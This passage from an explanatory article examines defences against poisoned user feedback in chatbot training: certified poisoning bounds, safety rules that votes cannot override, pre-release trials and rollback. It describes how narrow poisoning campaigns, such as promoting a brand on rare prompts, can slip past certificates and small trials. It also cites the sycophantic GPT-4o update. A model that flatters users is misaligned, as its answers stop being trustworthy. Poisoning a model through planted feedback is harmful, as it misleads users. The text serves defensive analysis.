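In tests with images, the researchers let attackers corrupt between 1% and 5% of the examples, and none of the attacks they tried did more damage than the certified maximum. They also tested the method on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They used BERT, an older language model, to convert each prompt and answer into numbers, which they reduced to 30 main dimensions. A simple reward model predicted the score as a weighted sum of these. Poorly chosen training settings left this model vulnerable to attackers who adapted, and the researchers could use the certificates to identify safer settings.

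These methods are far from certifying a chatbot, because the certificates cover simple linear models and Bose and colleagues leave deep neural networks to future work. The developer also has to assume a maximum share of poisoned data, which a large campaign could exceed.

A narrow attack can also go unnoticed when the certified error is low. If one brand appears in one of every 10,000 prompts, ruining all the answers about it would raise the share of bad answers by only 0.01 percentage points. The developer would need a separate certificate for that subject, and would have to know that it was needed. The settings that limit attackers also make the model respond less to honest votes, which would probably matter most where honest votes are rare.

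### Rules that votes cannot override

A rule that ignores every vote is trivially impossible to manipulate, as *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (2018) notes. Nobody would run a whole feedback system that way, but ignoring votes makes sense for a few safety rules.

OpenAI says it starts with the principles in its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, and uses signals such as thumbs votes to help teach the models to apply them. Votes can still weaken a principle if training treats it as one reward among several. The GPT-4o update showed this risk when a new signal from votes helped weaken the main reward signal. For example, if a dangerous answer loses two points for safety but gains three for popularity, it comes out one point ahead. If the developer instead discards every answer that breaks the safety rule before adding up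 the points, votes cannot make up for the violation.

A fixed safety rule doesn't stop users from voting to promote a brand, and honest users can't remove a bad rule by voting. If a chatbot refuses to discuss overdoses, nurses who give its refusals a thumbs down won't change the rule, however good their reasons, so they need another way to reach the developer. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that such limits concentrate power in whoever sets them, although ordinary training also gives power to whoever chooses the labellers.

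### Tests before release, and rollback

If poisoned feedback gets past the earlier limits, the developer may still catch its effects before release. OpenAI describes giving a promising model to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs votes, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The GPT-4o update went through such a trial and was still released. According to the forum post *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, OpenAI now lets problems with a model's behaviour block a launch and has added an "alpha" testing phase.

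General tests are good at catching common faults. A behaviour that affects one prompt in 100 will almost certainly appear in a random test of 1,000 prompts, but one that affects one prompt in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance. A developer can improve the odds by finding subjects on which a few accounts cast most of the votes, then asking the old and new models the same questions about them. This could expose a planted claim without anyone deciding which voters were honest, but it would also create more work and delay changes that a small group of enthusiasts sincerely wanted.

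Small groups may also be missing from a trial. If a preference or vulnerability affects one user in 1,000, a trial with 500 randomly chosen users has about a 61% chance of including nobody affected. Volunteers for early testing could be even less representative. Developers can recruit people from groups they know about, but this does not help with groups they have not noticed.

Rolling back to an earlier version limits how long a fault lasts once somebody finds it. With a five-hour training cycle like Composer's, a developer could release 14 versions, each building on the last, in the three days that OpenAI took to begin withdrawing the GPT-4o update. The developer would have to keep the older versions and work out which was the last good one. Returning to it would also remove any improvements made since then, including fixes for problems that heavy users had spent time reporting.

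Poisoned votes remain in storage after the developer restores an old model, and the fault may return if the developer trains on them again. To delete only a campaign's votes, the developer has to know which accounts cast them. That could be difficult for a company such as Anthropic, which removes user IDs from feedback before using it. If no other record connected the votes, the developer might have to discard everyone's feedback on the affected subject.
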